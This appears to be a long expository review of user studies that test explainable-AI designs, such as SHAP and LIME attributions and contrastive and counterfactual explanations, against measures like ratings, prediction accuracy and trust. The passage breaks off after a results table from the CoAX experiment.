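# User studies of AI explanations designed on social-science principles

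## The explanation designs and the outputs they were meant to replace

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research tries to give people reasons for what an AI system predicts, decides or does. People need these reasons because many accurate models, including deep neural networks, combine so many numbers that nobody can follow a decision by reading them. The best-known tools explain an output by giving each input a score. Other researchers, drawing on philosophy and psychology, object that people do not explain things to one another this way and have proposed designs closer to human explanation. User studies show people these designs and measure whether anything improves.

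### Feature attribution

A feature is one piece of a model's input, such as an applicant's income or a patch of an image. Feature attribution gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to one output. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018) uses "attribution methods" as another name for local explanations, which explain a single prediction rather than the whole model. Users usually see the numbers as a ranked list, a bar chart or, for images, a saliency map, which colours the regions that contributed most.

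Six methods that looked quite different turned out to share one form, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Each approximates the model's output for an input x by a sum:

f(x) ≈ φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here φ₀ is a baseline output and φᵢ is the contribution of feature i. LIME estimates the contributions by switching parts of the input on and off, recording the outputs, and fitting a linear model to the results close to the case being explained. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among the players who earned it, and treats the features as the players. A feature's contribution is the change in the expected output when that feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features can be added one at a time. For a linear model with independent features, this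 simplifies to φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the feature's weight times its difference from its average.

The arithmetic does not specify what it means for a feature to be absent, and different definitions can produce very different scores. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, imagined a removals firm whose model hires every man and no woman, and considered a male applicant who is a good lifter. SHAP, as originally defined, gives 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting ability. The model does not use lifting ability, but every good lifter in their made-up data is a man, so knowing that someone lifts well raises the expected output. KernelSHAP, a common approximation, fills in missing features without regard to such correlations and gives 0.10 and 0. An older method called IME gives 0.50 and 0. User studies that use "feature attribution" as the comparison are therefore not always comparing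 against the same thing.

### How people explain

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. His complaint was that most XAI work rested on the researchers' own intuition of a good explanation, and that the experts who build a model are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson. From the literature he drew the claim that human explanations are contrastive, selective and social. People ask why one thing happened instead of another. They expect one or two causes out of a great many. And they fit an explanation to what they believe the listener already knows. (He added that citing probabilities satisfies people less than citing causes.)

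The contrastive claim has the most exact formulation. The philosopher Peter Lipton called P the fact and Q the foil in the question "why P rather than Q?". His Difference Condition requires the answer to cite a cause of P together with "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q". Miller (2018) based a formal model on this condition in *Contrastive Explanation*. Suppose an image classifier labels a picture "crow". An attribution would highlight the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. Someone who asks why it is a crow rather than a magpie already knows it is a bird, and a magpie has a beak and feathers too. The useful answer is that a magpie has white plumage and this bird has none.

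A contrastive answer should be easier to process for two reasons. First, it is shorter, because it leaves out whatever the fact and the foil have in common, and the explainer does not need to know all the causes. Miller cites a psychologist's diagram of a story about a fatal car accident. The story is only a few paragraphs long, but the diagram contains more than 20 events and 30 causes, of which people mention a handful. Second, the foil shows what the questioner does not understand, since people tend to ask "why?" when they expected something else.

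Not everyone accepts that all why-questions are contrastive. The philosopher Dennis Temple held that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", an ordinary question about a compound fact. Lipton replied that a full answer to Temple's version would have to explain both P and not-Q completely, which is more than the questioner wants. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber accept contrastive questions but think some questions, typically those asked from curiosity, have no foil and call for an unbroken causal story.

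Most of the experimental evidence in Miller's review comes from people explaining things to other people or to themselves. In a study by Chin-Parker and Cantelon, for instance, participants who explained why a robot belonged to a category picked out the features that separate the categories, while participants who only described the robots mentioned more features overall. This is evidence about the explanations people produce. Miller argues that people also do better when a machine gives them explanations of the same kind, but doesn't present this as a finding.

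### One choice explained in several ways

An invented example shows how the designs differ. A model scores flats for a renter and recommends flat A over flat B. Three features contribute to each flat's score, which is measured from the same baseline for both.

| | Rent | Commute | Street noise | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat A | +4 | +3 | −1 | 6 |
| Flat B | +4 | +1 | 0 | 5 |
| A minus B | 0 | +2 | −1 | +1 |

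An attribution list for flat A ranks rent first, then commute, then noise. Its numbers are correct, but rent contributes exactly as much to flat B, so it cannot explain why the model preferred A. The same content in words ("A has a low rent and a short commute, though the street is noisy") is a unilateral explanation, which gives the reasons for a choice without comparing it with an alternative.

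A contrastive explanation uses the bottom row. It omits rent and cites the commute, which favours A by 2, and the noise, which favours B by 1. Together these give A a net advantage of 1, which is the whole gap between the two totals.

A selective explanation presents only some of the model's reasons, and which ones depends on the selection rule. A rule that keeps the two largest contributions to A gives rent and commute, which does not distinguish the flats. A rule that keeps the largest difference between the flats gives only the commute: "A, because it is closer to work." Miller's review lists further criteria that people use, such as how unusual a cause is. People explain the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger by its faulty seals and not by the oxygen in the air, because oxygen is present at every launch. For the same reason, an explanation could omit the rent for a renter who knows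 that every flat on the list is affordable. However, the commute-only explanation also omits the one feature that counts against A, which a light sleeper would want to know.

A counterfactual explanation states a change in the input that would have changed the output. If the average flat is 40 minutes from work and every ten minutes of travel subtracts one point, flat A, ten minutes away, gets +3 for its commute, and flat B, 30 minutes away, gets +1. If A were 20 minutes away, its commute would add only 2 points, and the flats would tie at 5. The counterfactual explanation is the only version that includes this threshold: "If flat A had been more than 20 minutes from work, the model would have recommended B."

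If a software agent acts on the scores and applies for flat A at eleven at night, the table explains why A ranks above B, but not why the agent applied or why it did so at that hour. A goal-based explanation would be that the agent was trying to secure a flat before the renter's lease ran out and had information that another applicant would apply in the morning. People readily explain behaviour this way. Miller recounts a 1944 experiment in which Heider and Simmel showed viewers a film of two triangles and a circle moving about, and the viewers described the shapes as having intentions and emotions. The psychologist Bertram Malle later found that people explain intentional acts by reasons, chiefly desires and beliefs, and unintentional ones by causes. Knowing the goal also lets people make predictions that they could not make from a list of scores. For example, they can expect the agent to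 telephone the landlord if the website fails.

### Shapley values as contrastive statements

Attribution and contrast are less sharply distinct than the example of the flats suggests. An attribution always compares the output with a baseline, and a baseline can be read as a foil. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that SHAP values are an answer to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the model's average output. For flat A, they explain why the output is 6 points above the average, but the renter wanted a comparison with flat B.

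Merrick and Taly address this by choosing a baseline that suits the question. They compute Shapley values against a specific reference input, averaging over several if needed. With flat B as the reference, the linear formula becomes wᵢ(x_A,i − x_B,i), and the scores are 0, +2 and −1. An ordinary attribution method thus produces the contrastive row of the table, which is why *The Explanation Game* presents its attributions as contrastive explanations. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) also starts from Shapley values, using them to find which factors work for or against a classification.

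Kumar and colleagues object that the average output may be one that no real case produces, so nobody could have expected it. A better reference fixes that, but a Shapley value still averages many small comparisons, one for each set of features already present, while people think some contrasts matter far more than others. They adapt Lipton's example of beetles that grow long wings at certain temperatures if they carry either of two mutations. To someone comparing them with normal beetles, temperature is the better explanation, because every long-winged beetle needed it and neither mutation was necessary. A Shapley value divides the credit among the temperature and both mutations. The objection to averaging has little force for a linear model like the one for the flats, because a feature's contribution is the same whatever else is present. It matters for models in which features interact,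 which are the models people most need explained.

### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

Contrastive and counterfactual explanations both involve something that did not happen, and writers often conflate them. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) calls the counterfactual explanation contrastive because it points to input changes that would have led to another outcome. Miller distinguishes the foil of a contrastive explanation, which is an outcome that did not occur, from the counterfactual, which in theories of causation is a situation in which the cause did not occur.

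In the example of the flats, a large enough rise in A's rent would also have changed the recommendation to B. A counterfactual explanation can therefore correctly cite rent, while a contrastive explanation leaves it out because the flats' current rents do not distinguish them. The two kinds of explanation can also differ when there are many possible outputs. A small edit to the picture of the crow may change the label to "raven", which is a valid counterfactual but does not help someone who asked about magpies.

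Most of the difference between contrastive and counterfactual explanations disappears when a system has only two outputs. For a refused loan applicant, the only possible foil is approval, so any change that removes the refusal produces approval. "Refused rather than approved because your income was too low" and "with a higher income you would have been approved" then use the same fact, though the applicant learns how much higher only if the counterfactual includes a figure. Miller's formal model includes such a case, a check that can only pass or fail.

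Contrastive explanations also differ less from feature attributions when there are only two classes. If a single score decides between approval and refusal, each feature's contribution to refusal is its contribution to approval with the sign reversed. Subtracting one set of contributions from the other doubles every number without changing the ranking. Lipton had reached a similar conclusion on different grounds, arguing that asking "why P rather than not-P?" amounts to asking for all the causes of P. An experiment on a yes-or-no decision can still test how people respond to contrastive wording, but the contrast does little to narrow down the causes they have to consider, which is what made it attractive.

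With more than two outputs, a designer must also choose a foil, the alternative that the explanation contrasts with the actual output. People often leave the foil unstated when they ask why something happened. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but a poor answer to why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning. A system can ask the user for the foil, use the second-ranked output, or predict the foil from the choices people make on the same task.

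### What the experiments measure

Researchers have tested these designs against several outcomes, and a design can succeed on one and fail on another.

| Outcome | What participants do | What researchers count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings | Judge how clear, satisfying or trustworthy an explanation seems | Points on a scale, or choices between explanations |
| Forward simulation | Predict what the system will output on a new case | Share of correct predictions |
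| Decision accuracy | Make a final decision with the AI's help | Share of correct final decisions |
| Overreliance | Decide in cases where the AI is wrong | Share of wrong recommendations followed |
| Learning | Work on new cases without the AI, after practising with it | Performance without help |
| Recourse success | Try to change the facts behind an unfavourable decision | Share of attempts that make it favourable |

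Ratings are the easiest to collect but the hardest to interpret, because people often believe they understand a mechanism until they are asked to explain it step by step. Forward simulation tests understanding directly, but better understanding does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which people who saw a transparent model with few features predicted its outputs more accurately but were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake.

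Decision accuracy has to be interpreted alongside overreliance, because an explanation can raise both. If an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100 and people working alone are right in 65, an explanation that persuaded everyone to follow the AI every time would raise accuracy from 65 to 80 per cent, but people would also accept all 20 of its errors. To score above 80 per cent, they would have to reject some of those errors while keeping nearly all of the AI's correct advice.

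People seeking recourse instead need to know whether to raise or lower an input. Kumar and colleagues give a model with one input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0 over the population. A person with x = 1 scores 2, the highest possible, and the Shapley value of the input is +2. Someone who took that positive value as a reason to raise x further would lower the score, for example to 1 at x = 2.

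### Control groups, effect sizes and null results

To test whether a design causes an improvement, researchers randomly assign participants to a group that sees it or to a control group, or they show each participant every version in varying order. The meaning of the result depends on what the control group gets, which may be no AI at all, the AI's recommendation alone, or the recommendation with a feature attribution. If people with contrastive explanations outperform people who work without any AI, the recommendation alone may account for the whole gain.

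Studies use different scales, so they often report the size of a difference as Cohen's d. This is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within a group. If two groups average 70 and 65 per cent on a test, and the standard deviation within each is 10 points, d is 0.5. About 69 per cent of the better group would then score above the other group's average, if scores follow a bell curve. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

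A result is statistically significant, at the usual threshold, if a difference at least that large would appear less than 5 per cent of the time when the designs had equal effects. A non-significant result from a small study does not show that the effects are equal, because the study could easily have missed a real difference. With 30 people in each group, it would miss a true difference of d = 0.5 slightly more than half the time. If it observed d = 0.1, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.6, so the real effect could plausibly be a moderate harm or a moderate benefit. To show that two designs perform about equally, researchers have to say beforehand how small a difference would not matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

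Miller and others proposed these designs as improvements on attribution, so the most important comparison is with attribution, not with no explanation. Studies that include both comparisons are the most informative, because attribution may be easy to outperform. Kumar and colleagues cite an evaluation by Weerts and others that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. If people do worse with attribution than with the recommendation alone, a new design could outperform attribution and still not help them.

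## Studies that ask people to rate or choose explanations

Many user studies rely on people's opinions of an explanation, collected as ratings, rankings or choices between two versions. Few also ask for opinions of feature attribution.

### A contrastive method for face images

*Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2020) included attribution. It introduced a method called CEM-MAF and tested it on celebrity photographs that a neural network had sorted into eight classes by age, sex and whether the person was smiling. For a given face, CEM-MAF searches for a similar, realistic picture that the network puts in another class. Separate classifiers score 11 attributes, such as heavy makeup, brown hair and high cheekbones. The search penalises any fall in these scores and any unnecessary rise, so the new picture should have a few attributes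 added and none removed.

Luss and colleagues call the additions pertinent negatives, because they had to be absent for the original label to hold. One face counted as not smiling, for example, because it lacked high cheekbones. The method also finds a pertinent positive, the smallest set of image patches that would get the same label if the rest of the picture were blanked out. The foil is whichever class the search arrives at, so the viewer doesn't choose it.

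The researchers recruited 200 information technology workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each of them 24 trials. In each trial, participants saw a face, the network's label and one explanation, which came from CEM-MAF, LIME or Grad-CAM (a method that draws a heat map of the regions that most affected the output). They rated the explanation's usefulness on five levels, from not understanding it to completely understanding which features the system had used. A second explanation then appeared under the first, and they rated how much it added. Half of the participants saw pertinent positives and pertinent negatives as separate explanations.

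CEM-MAF got the highest usefulness ratings, with what Luss and colleagues call a "clear, albeit, slight advantage". Most of that advantage came from the pertinent negatives, while the pertinent positives were rated about as useful as Grad-CAM. CEM-MAF also got higher ratings for added value from participants who had already seen LIME or Grad-CAM than those methods got from participants who had already seen CEM-MAF.

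This advantage is hard to attribute to the contrast, because the pertinent negatives were also the only explanations that stated their reasons in words. With the others, participants had to work out what a highlighted patch of cheek meant. Luss and colleagues think that stating the reasons directly was probably why people found the pertinent negatives most useful, and they suggest adding text to the visual methods. The comparison may also have been unfair to LIME, because the researchers limited it to as many patches as the pertinent positive had, to keep the two equal. In a separate test on the same dataset, LIME had highlighted about 75 patches and the pertinent positives 16. Participants in the survey found visual explanations with few patches less useful.

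### Explanations of decisions about people

Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, presented every explanation in words and varied the situation. They analysed responses from 698 US residents surveyed in 2022. Each participant read one of six scenarios and then ranked six explanations of the AI's decision. The scenarios were a refused loan, a driving app that predicts a late arrival, a worrying or a reassuring medical diagnosis, and a good or a bad film recommendation.

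| Explanation | What it compares the person's case with | Reasons included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | Nothing | All |
| Counterfactual | A hypothetical version of the same person | Few |
| Contrast with others | Someone who got the opposite outcome | Few |
| Contrast with own past | An earlier occasion when the same person got the opposite outcome | Few |
| Case-based, short | Someone who got the same outcome | Few |
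| Case-based, full | Someone who got the same outcome | All |

Participants ranked the explanations by how sufficient, understandable, useful and trustworthy they were, and by overall preference. The complete explanation came first and the short case-based explanation came last on all five criteria. The counterfactual came second to last for sufficiency and understandability. Participants found it harder to pick out the important information in the complete explanation than in most of the others, but thought it helped them most to understand the decision.

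None of the six explanations was a feature attribution. The complete explanation comes closest because it gives all the reasons without comparing the case with another, but it has no scores. Its success is evidence against the idea that people want only one or two causes, at least when the full list takes only a few seconds to read. It is weaker evidence about contrast, because every contrastive explanation in the study was also brief, and participants may have disliked the brevity. The two case-based explanations make the same kind of comparison, and the one with more reasons did better.

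The ranking changed with the situation:

- After the refused loan, participants liked the counterfactual and the contrast with others best, and liked the complete explanation less than participants in other scenarios did.
- For the late arrival, the contrast with the person's own past did about as well as the complete explanation. It said that heavy snow had fallen the night before, while the usual on-time journey took place without snow.
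- For the worrying diagnosis, a high risk of acute coronary syndrome, the contrast with others did about as well as the complete explanation.

Ahn and colleagues conclude that contrastive and selective explanations are not "universally intuitive or advantageous". (In their discussion they also describe contrastive explanations as less effective when time is short or when the outcome is a win or a loss, which does not match these rankings.)

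The result for loans agrees with an earlier finding. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) reports two choice experiments on explanations of targeted advertising and loan decisions. Counterfactuals were unpopular unless they followed a negative outcome, such as a refused loan. This makes sense because a refused applicant already has approval in mind as the foil and wants to know how to get it, while someone given a good film recommendation may have no alternative in mind.

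Personal traits also had small effects. Participants with more education found the complete explanation more understandable, and those who felt less able to make sense of the information found the short case-based explanation more useful. Ahn and colleagues report effects mostly around 0.1 on a standardised scale, where 1 would mean that two measures rise and fall together exactly. Age had an effect only through other traits. Younger participants more often said they avoid decisions (0.14), and people who avoid decisions felt less able to deal with the information (−0.11). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of −0.015, far too small to justify giving younger users a different explanation.

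The written comments show sharper disagreements, though few participants mentioned comparisons. Thirteen disliked comparisons of any kind, and on average they ranked the complete explanation first. Another 14 disliked being compared with other people and ranked the counterfactual first. But 17 liked comparisons with people similar to themselves and ranked the two case-based explanations highest, though these had done poorly overall.

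### What makes people like an explanation

Most of the newer rating studies compare versions of a single design, so they can't show whether people prefer it to attribution, but they do give some idea of what people want from it. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analysed ratings of counterfactuals by 206 people. The best predictors of satisfaction were whether the suggested change was feasible and whether people believed it would work. Complexity seemed to be independent of the other qualities, so a longer explanation was not necessarily less satisfying.

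A very small study had a similar result. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) asked 15 people to choose between two versions of a semi-factual, a statement that the outcome would have been the same even if some input had been different. One version mentioned an additional feature that helped to explain why, and participants chose it 69 per cent of the time.

People's opinions of explanations are useful because an algorithm cannot easily anticipate them. Programs that generate counterfactuals usually look for the smallest change to the input, but a numerically small change may be very difficult for a particular person to make, and someone who thinks a suggestion is impossible will probably ignore it. In the pilot for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), researchers found a notable mismatch between the standard measures of a good counterfactual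 and the counterfactuals people preferred. They then asked 43 participants to choose between pairs of counterfactuals, one with the smaller total change and the other with the smaller change after weighting each feature by how hard it is to alter.

Ratings can mislead because they also measure how well an explanation fits what people already believe. In Ahn and colleagues' study, 135 participants justified their rankings by naming features they thought should or should not matter. "Income matters," one wrote about the loan. Others objected to explanations that mentioned gender, marriage or age. The researchers had written the explanations and treated them as accurate. If a real lender's model had relied on age, an explanation that cited only income would have pleased these participants but misinformed them.

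### Satisfaction and performance

Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2021), in *Are Contrastive Explanations Useful?*, collected ratings and also gave participants a task. They tried to satisfy Miller's criteria with a method called opt-aiNet, which starts with a population of candidate counterfactuals, copies them with random changes, keeps the ones closest to the original case and discards near-duplicates. Their "contrastive explanations" are therefore sets of counterfactuals. The distinction between contrastive and counterfactual explanations makes little difference here because a loan application has only two outcomes.

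Participants saw three refused applications and had to change each one just enough for a neural network to approve it. Some received counterfactuals from opt-aiNet or DiCE, an established program for generating them. Others received attributions from LIME and SHAP, either as a bar chart or as text, and a control group saw only the application. Participants rated their agreement with six statements about their explanation, with 5 as the highest rating.

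| Explanation | "Satisfying" | "Sufficient detail" | Refusals reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| opt-aiNet, one counterfactual | 3.59 | 3.67 | 63% |
| DiCE, one counterfactual | 3.36 | 3.55 | 59% |
| opt-aiNet, three counterfactuals | 4.27 | 3.80 | 67% |
| DiCE, three counterfactuals | 4.34 | 4.00 | 63% |
| Attribution, bar chart | 4.00 | 4.06 | 65% |
| Attribution, text | 4.08 | 4.07 | 63% |
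| No explanation | 3.47 | 3.57 | 67% |

Three counterfactuals were significantly more satisfying than one, and more satisfying than no explanation, but not significantly more satisfying than attribution. Putting the attributions into words made almost no difference to their ratings. The study is too small to settle any of this. The groups have between 27 and 63 results each, but these totals are all multiples of three, so they may count applications rather than people. If so, the smallest group had nine people. Forrest and colleagues also compared opt-aiNet with six other conditions on six statements. Three of these 36 tests were significant, and about two would be significant by chance alone.

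More surprisingly, the last column shows that people who saw no explanation reversed as many refusals as anyone else, although they were among the least satisfied. Forrest and colleagues think these participants already knew what lenders look for, such as a high income and a good credit grade. Participants who saw even one counterfactual should always have succeeded, since copying its values into the application would have reversed the refusal. Some participants may have made too small a change, because the instructions asked for the smallest one that would work.

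The counterfactuals did help people judge how much to change. People who saw them ended up with scores close to the approval threshold, while people with attributions or no explanation tended to change more than they needed to. Attributions don't show how far a value has to move. Participants still rated attributions and counterfactuals as similarly satisfying, so the ratings alone would not have revealed this difference.

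Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested whether people can tell a useful explanation from an empty one. Their 189 participants practised choosing the age at which people should claim US Social Security (the state pension) to get the largest total payout. After each choice, they all saw the correct answer. One group also received an explanation that reflected how the calculation works, another received a "placebic" explanation, which sounds like a reason but adds no information, and a third received no explanation. Everyone then took a test without help.

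The group with real explanations made significantly smaller errors on the test than the placebic group, but participants rated the two kinds of explanation as equally satisfying. With 63 people in each group, a simple comparison would detect a difference of d = 0.5 about 80 per cent of the time, so a small difference in satisfaction could have been missed. The benefit over no explanation was less certain, as it was significant for the bonus money participants earned from accurate answers (p = 0.036) but not for the size of their errors (p = 0.073).

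Ratings of trust have a similar weakness, because people may say they trust a system and then overrule it. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured trust by what people did. In the study, 236 participants estimated house prices with an AI's help under four conditions: no explanation, feature importance scores, a counterfactual with exact values, and a counterfactual with ranges of values. Later, participants chose whether the AI's estimate or their own should count.

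Only the group with ranges chose the AI significantly more often than the control group. The explanation types did not differ significantly from each other, so the study does not establish that ranges are better than feature importance, although Röber and colleagues describe ranges as superior to the other explanations. When the researchers hid three of the ten features of a house, every group chose the AI in most trials, and the explanations made no significant difference.

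## Experiments on predicting what the system will do

In a forward simulation test, participants usually practice on a series of cases, seeing the system's output and an explanation for each, before they predict its output on new cases. Researchers score each prediction against the system's actual output, even when that output was wrong. With two possible outputs, a person who guesses at random will be correct about half the time.

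Prediction scores depend on whether people can see the explanations during the test, because many explanations reveal the output. For example, "With a higher income you would have been approved" only makes sense after a refusal, so anyone who can read it can predict the outcome. If researchers remove the explanations, scores reflect what people have learned about the system, but also what they knew beforehand. Most people could guess that a lender's model will refuse an applicant with no income.

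### Counterfactual and causal explanations of the same verdict

In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) tested 127 people with a simulated app called SafeLimit, which judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five features: units of alcohol, body weight, time spent drinking, gender, and whether the person's stomach was full or empty. Its verdicts came from the Widmark equation, a common way of estimating blood alcohol.

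In the training phase, participants judged whether each of 40 people was over the limit. After each answer, they saw the app's verdict and one sentence about it. For example, for John, who drank 4 units and was over the limit, the counterfactual group read that he would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units. The causal group read that he was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and the control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then predicted the app's verdict on 40 new people, without explanations or feedback. At the end, they rated how satisfying the explanations were and how much they trusted the app.

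| Sentence shown in training | Correct predictions, both phases | Satisfaction | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Description only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

(Satisfaction and trust are totals over eight statements each.)

The counterfactual group made significantly more correct predictions than the control group (p = 0.003), about four more in every 80. Warren and colleagues report an effect size of d = 0.22, but dividing the difference by their reported standard deviations gives nearly 0.6, a medium effect. The counterfactual and causal groups did not differ significantly. Based on the same figures, the true difference could plausibly range from about 1.5 percentage points in favour of causal sentences to about 6 points in favour of counterfactuals. Counterfactuals may therefore be better than causal sentences or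 about as good.

Even the best group was wrong more than a third of the time. People improved with practice on gender and stomach fullness, which have only two values each, but not on weight, drinking time or units. The pattern was the same whichever sentence people had read, so the explanations did not cause it. Warren and colleagues suggest that a program should mention features with few values when there is a choice.

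The groups ranked differently on the ratings than on the predictions. The counterfactual group was significantly more satisfied than the causal group (d = 0.76) and trusted the app more (d = 0.88). Neither group differed significantly from the control group on either scale, though the causal group was, if anything, less satisfied than the control group, which had been given no reason. One possible explanation is that the causal sentence added very little. Participants could already see in a table that John had drunk 4 units, while the counterfactual gave them a new number.

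Each causal sentence names only one feature and its value, so it is not a substitute for a feature attribution, which would have scored all five features and might have shown that John's full stomach counted in his favour. The researchers changed one feature of each case until the verdict flipped, then wrote both the counterfactual and the causal sentence about that feature. The two kinds of sentence were therefore equally selective, and the experiment tested whether mentioning an alternative helps.

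Counterfactual explanations could help people see why a feature matters, because a counterfactual seems to make people consider both what happened and what might have happened. In eye-tracking experiments that Warren and colleagues cite, people who heard a causal statement looked at one picture, while people who heard a counterfactual looked at several. Counterfactuals also take more mental effort.

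### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, compared the same two kinds of sentence in four experiments with 731 participants. Some participants used SafeLimit, and others used ChemSafe, an invented app that judged whether a chemical was safe to handle. ChemSafe had the same cases and logic as SafeLimit, but its variables had technical names, so units of alcohol became pH and drinking time became exposure time. Most people have beliefs about alcohol and driving, but few know which pH values are safe.

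In the first experiment, participants rated how helpful they found each of 16 explanations and then predicted the app's verdict on 16 new cases. They rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal sentences but predicted no better after reading them (p = 0.71). Accuracy varied much more by topic, with participants right 66 per cent of the time about alcohol and 56 per cent about chemicals.

Most of the sentences in this experiment were vague. A counterfactual might use "more units" where the matching causal sentence used "few units", so neither gave people a threshold to remember. That may be why counterfactuals did not improve predictions. The two sentences also had nearly the same content, which suggests that people prefer counterfactuals partly for their wording.

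The second experiment asked participants to imagine that each new case was about them, and to decide whether they would drive or handle the chemical. The researchers counted a decision as accurate if it matched the app's verdict. This time the counterfactual group made more accurate decisions (p ≈ 0.03), although the difference in helpfulness ratings narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068). Celar and Byrne connect this result to earlier research in which counterfactual thinking helped people plan their future actions.

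However, the advantage was not consistent. Counterfactuals led to clearly better decisions in eight of the 16 cases, and causal sentences did in six. Counterfactuals worked better when the correct answer was that it was safe to go ahead, and causal sentences worked better when it was unsafe. In both situations, the more effective sentence mentioned the danger. A counterfactual about a driver under the limit describes how he could have been over it, and a causal sentence about a driver over the limit states that he was. Mentioning a bad outcome may therefore matter more than using a counterfactual.

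The last two experiments reversed every verdict and every explanation, so that the apps were always wrong. Participants saw 16 of these wrong verdicts before the test. Their predictions then matched the app 52 per cent of the time for chemicals but only 42 per cent for alcohol, which is worse than guessing. For alcohol, they seem to have predicted the verdict they thought was correct, not the one the app would give. This is a problem for forward simulation in general, because when people know the subject, a high score may show only that the AI behaves as they would expect. Counterfactual and causal sentences did equally well in these experiments for both accuracy and helpfulness.

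Warren and colleagues worry that an explanation people like but don't learn from could lead them to trust an app they don't understand. They cite an experiment by van der Waa and others in which contrastive rules made people feel they understood a system better but didn't improve their predictions. Warren and colleagues' own data are less alarming, because people who read counterfactuals did not trust SafeLimit significantly more than people who read bare descriptions. The gap in ratings between counterfactual and causal sentences therefore partly reflects how little people liked the causal ones.

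### Attribution against counterfactuals for house prices

Unlike these two studies, the house-price study by Röber and colleagues tested feature attribution. It compared SHAP scores with two kinds of counterfactual and with no explanation. The counterfactuals gave changes that would lower the AI's estimate by €50,000, either as exact values (a point counterfactual) or as ranges (an interval counterfactual).

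In the first block of the experiment, participants saw 20 houses one at a time, each with the AI's estimate and an explanation. They estimated each house's true price and then learned the actual figure. The researchers compared each group's errors with those of the control group, after adjusting for gender, education and age.

| Explanation | Difference in error from the control group | p |
| --- | --- | --- |
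| Feature importance (SHAP) | −0.097 | 0.163 |
| Point counterfactual | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Interval counterfactual | −0.164 | below 0.05 |

A negative number means smaller errors. The numbers are on a transformed and standardised scale, so they don't convert directly into euros. Only the interval group did significantly better than the control group.

The price estimates do not support Röber and colleagues' claim that intervals are superior, either. Intervals and feature importance differ by 0.067, which is less than the difference of 0.097 between feature importance and no explanation, and even that larger difference was not significant. One design can differ significantly from a control group while another just misses significance, even if the two designs do not reliably differ from each other.

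The first block did not test forward simulation either, because participants could see the AI's estimate. People tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the AI, so anyone who stayed closer to its estimate would probably have made smaller errors even without understanding the model. Röber and colleagues nevertheless treat smaller errors as a sign that people understood the model better.

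The second block did test forward simulation. Participants saw 20 more houses without the AI's estimate or an explanation, and had to estimate both the true price and what the AI would say. After each answer they saw the true price, the AI's estimate and the explanation for it. No group was significantly better than another at either task. By the end, participants had seen up to 40 explanations, and neither SHAP scores nor either kind of counterfactual had made them measurably better at predicting the AI. (In the third block, they chose whether to rely on the AI or on themselves.)

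The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one explanation group, and everyone completed all three blocks. The abstract calls the experiment "within-subjects", which would mean that each participant saw every type of explanation. Because different people saw different explanations, individual differences make real effects of the explanations harder to detect. The 236 participants were split into four groups averaging 59 people, and a simple comparison of two groups that size would miss a true difference of d = 0.5 nearly a quarter of the time.

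Röber and colleagues also randomised whether participants saw the explanations as sentences, a table or a graphic. Adjusting for format, and for participants' experience with AI and with buying a house, barely changed the interval result (−0.159), so format probably does not account for it. The study is less informative about whether some explanations work better in certain formats, because each of the 12 combinations of four explanation groups and three formats had about 20 people.

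### How people use attribution scores

A larger experiment shows why attribution can look very effective in a prediction test and still teach people little. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) recruited 335 people to predict the output of a model that sorted cases into two types. Each person worked with one of three datasets, on income, forest type or wine quality, and every case had five features. One group saw attributions, with bars pointing towards one type or the other. Another saw "importance" scores, the same numbers with the negative ones removed, and the control group saw no scores.

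Participants completed two sessions. In each, they practised on ten cases, predicting the output without the scores, then with them, and then seeing the answer. They were then tested on 18 cases with the scores visible and 18 with the scores hidden.

| | Income | Forest type | Wine quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution, visible during the test | 86% | 95% | 84% |
| Importance, visible during the test | 80% | 62% | 65% |
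| Attribution, hidden during the test | 80% | 57% | 67% |
| Importance, hidden during the test | 74% | 59% | 69% |
| No explanation at any point | 68% | 58% | 61% |

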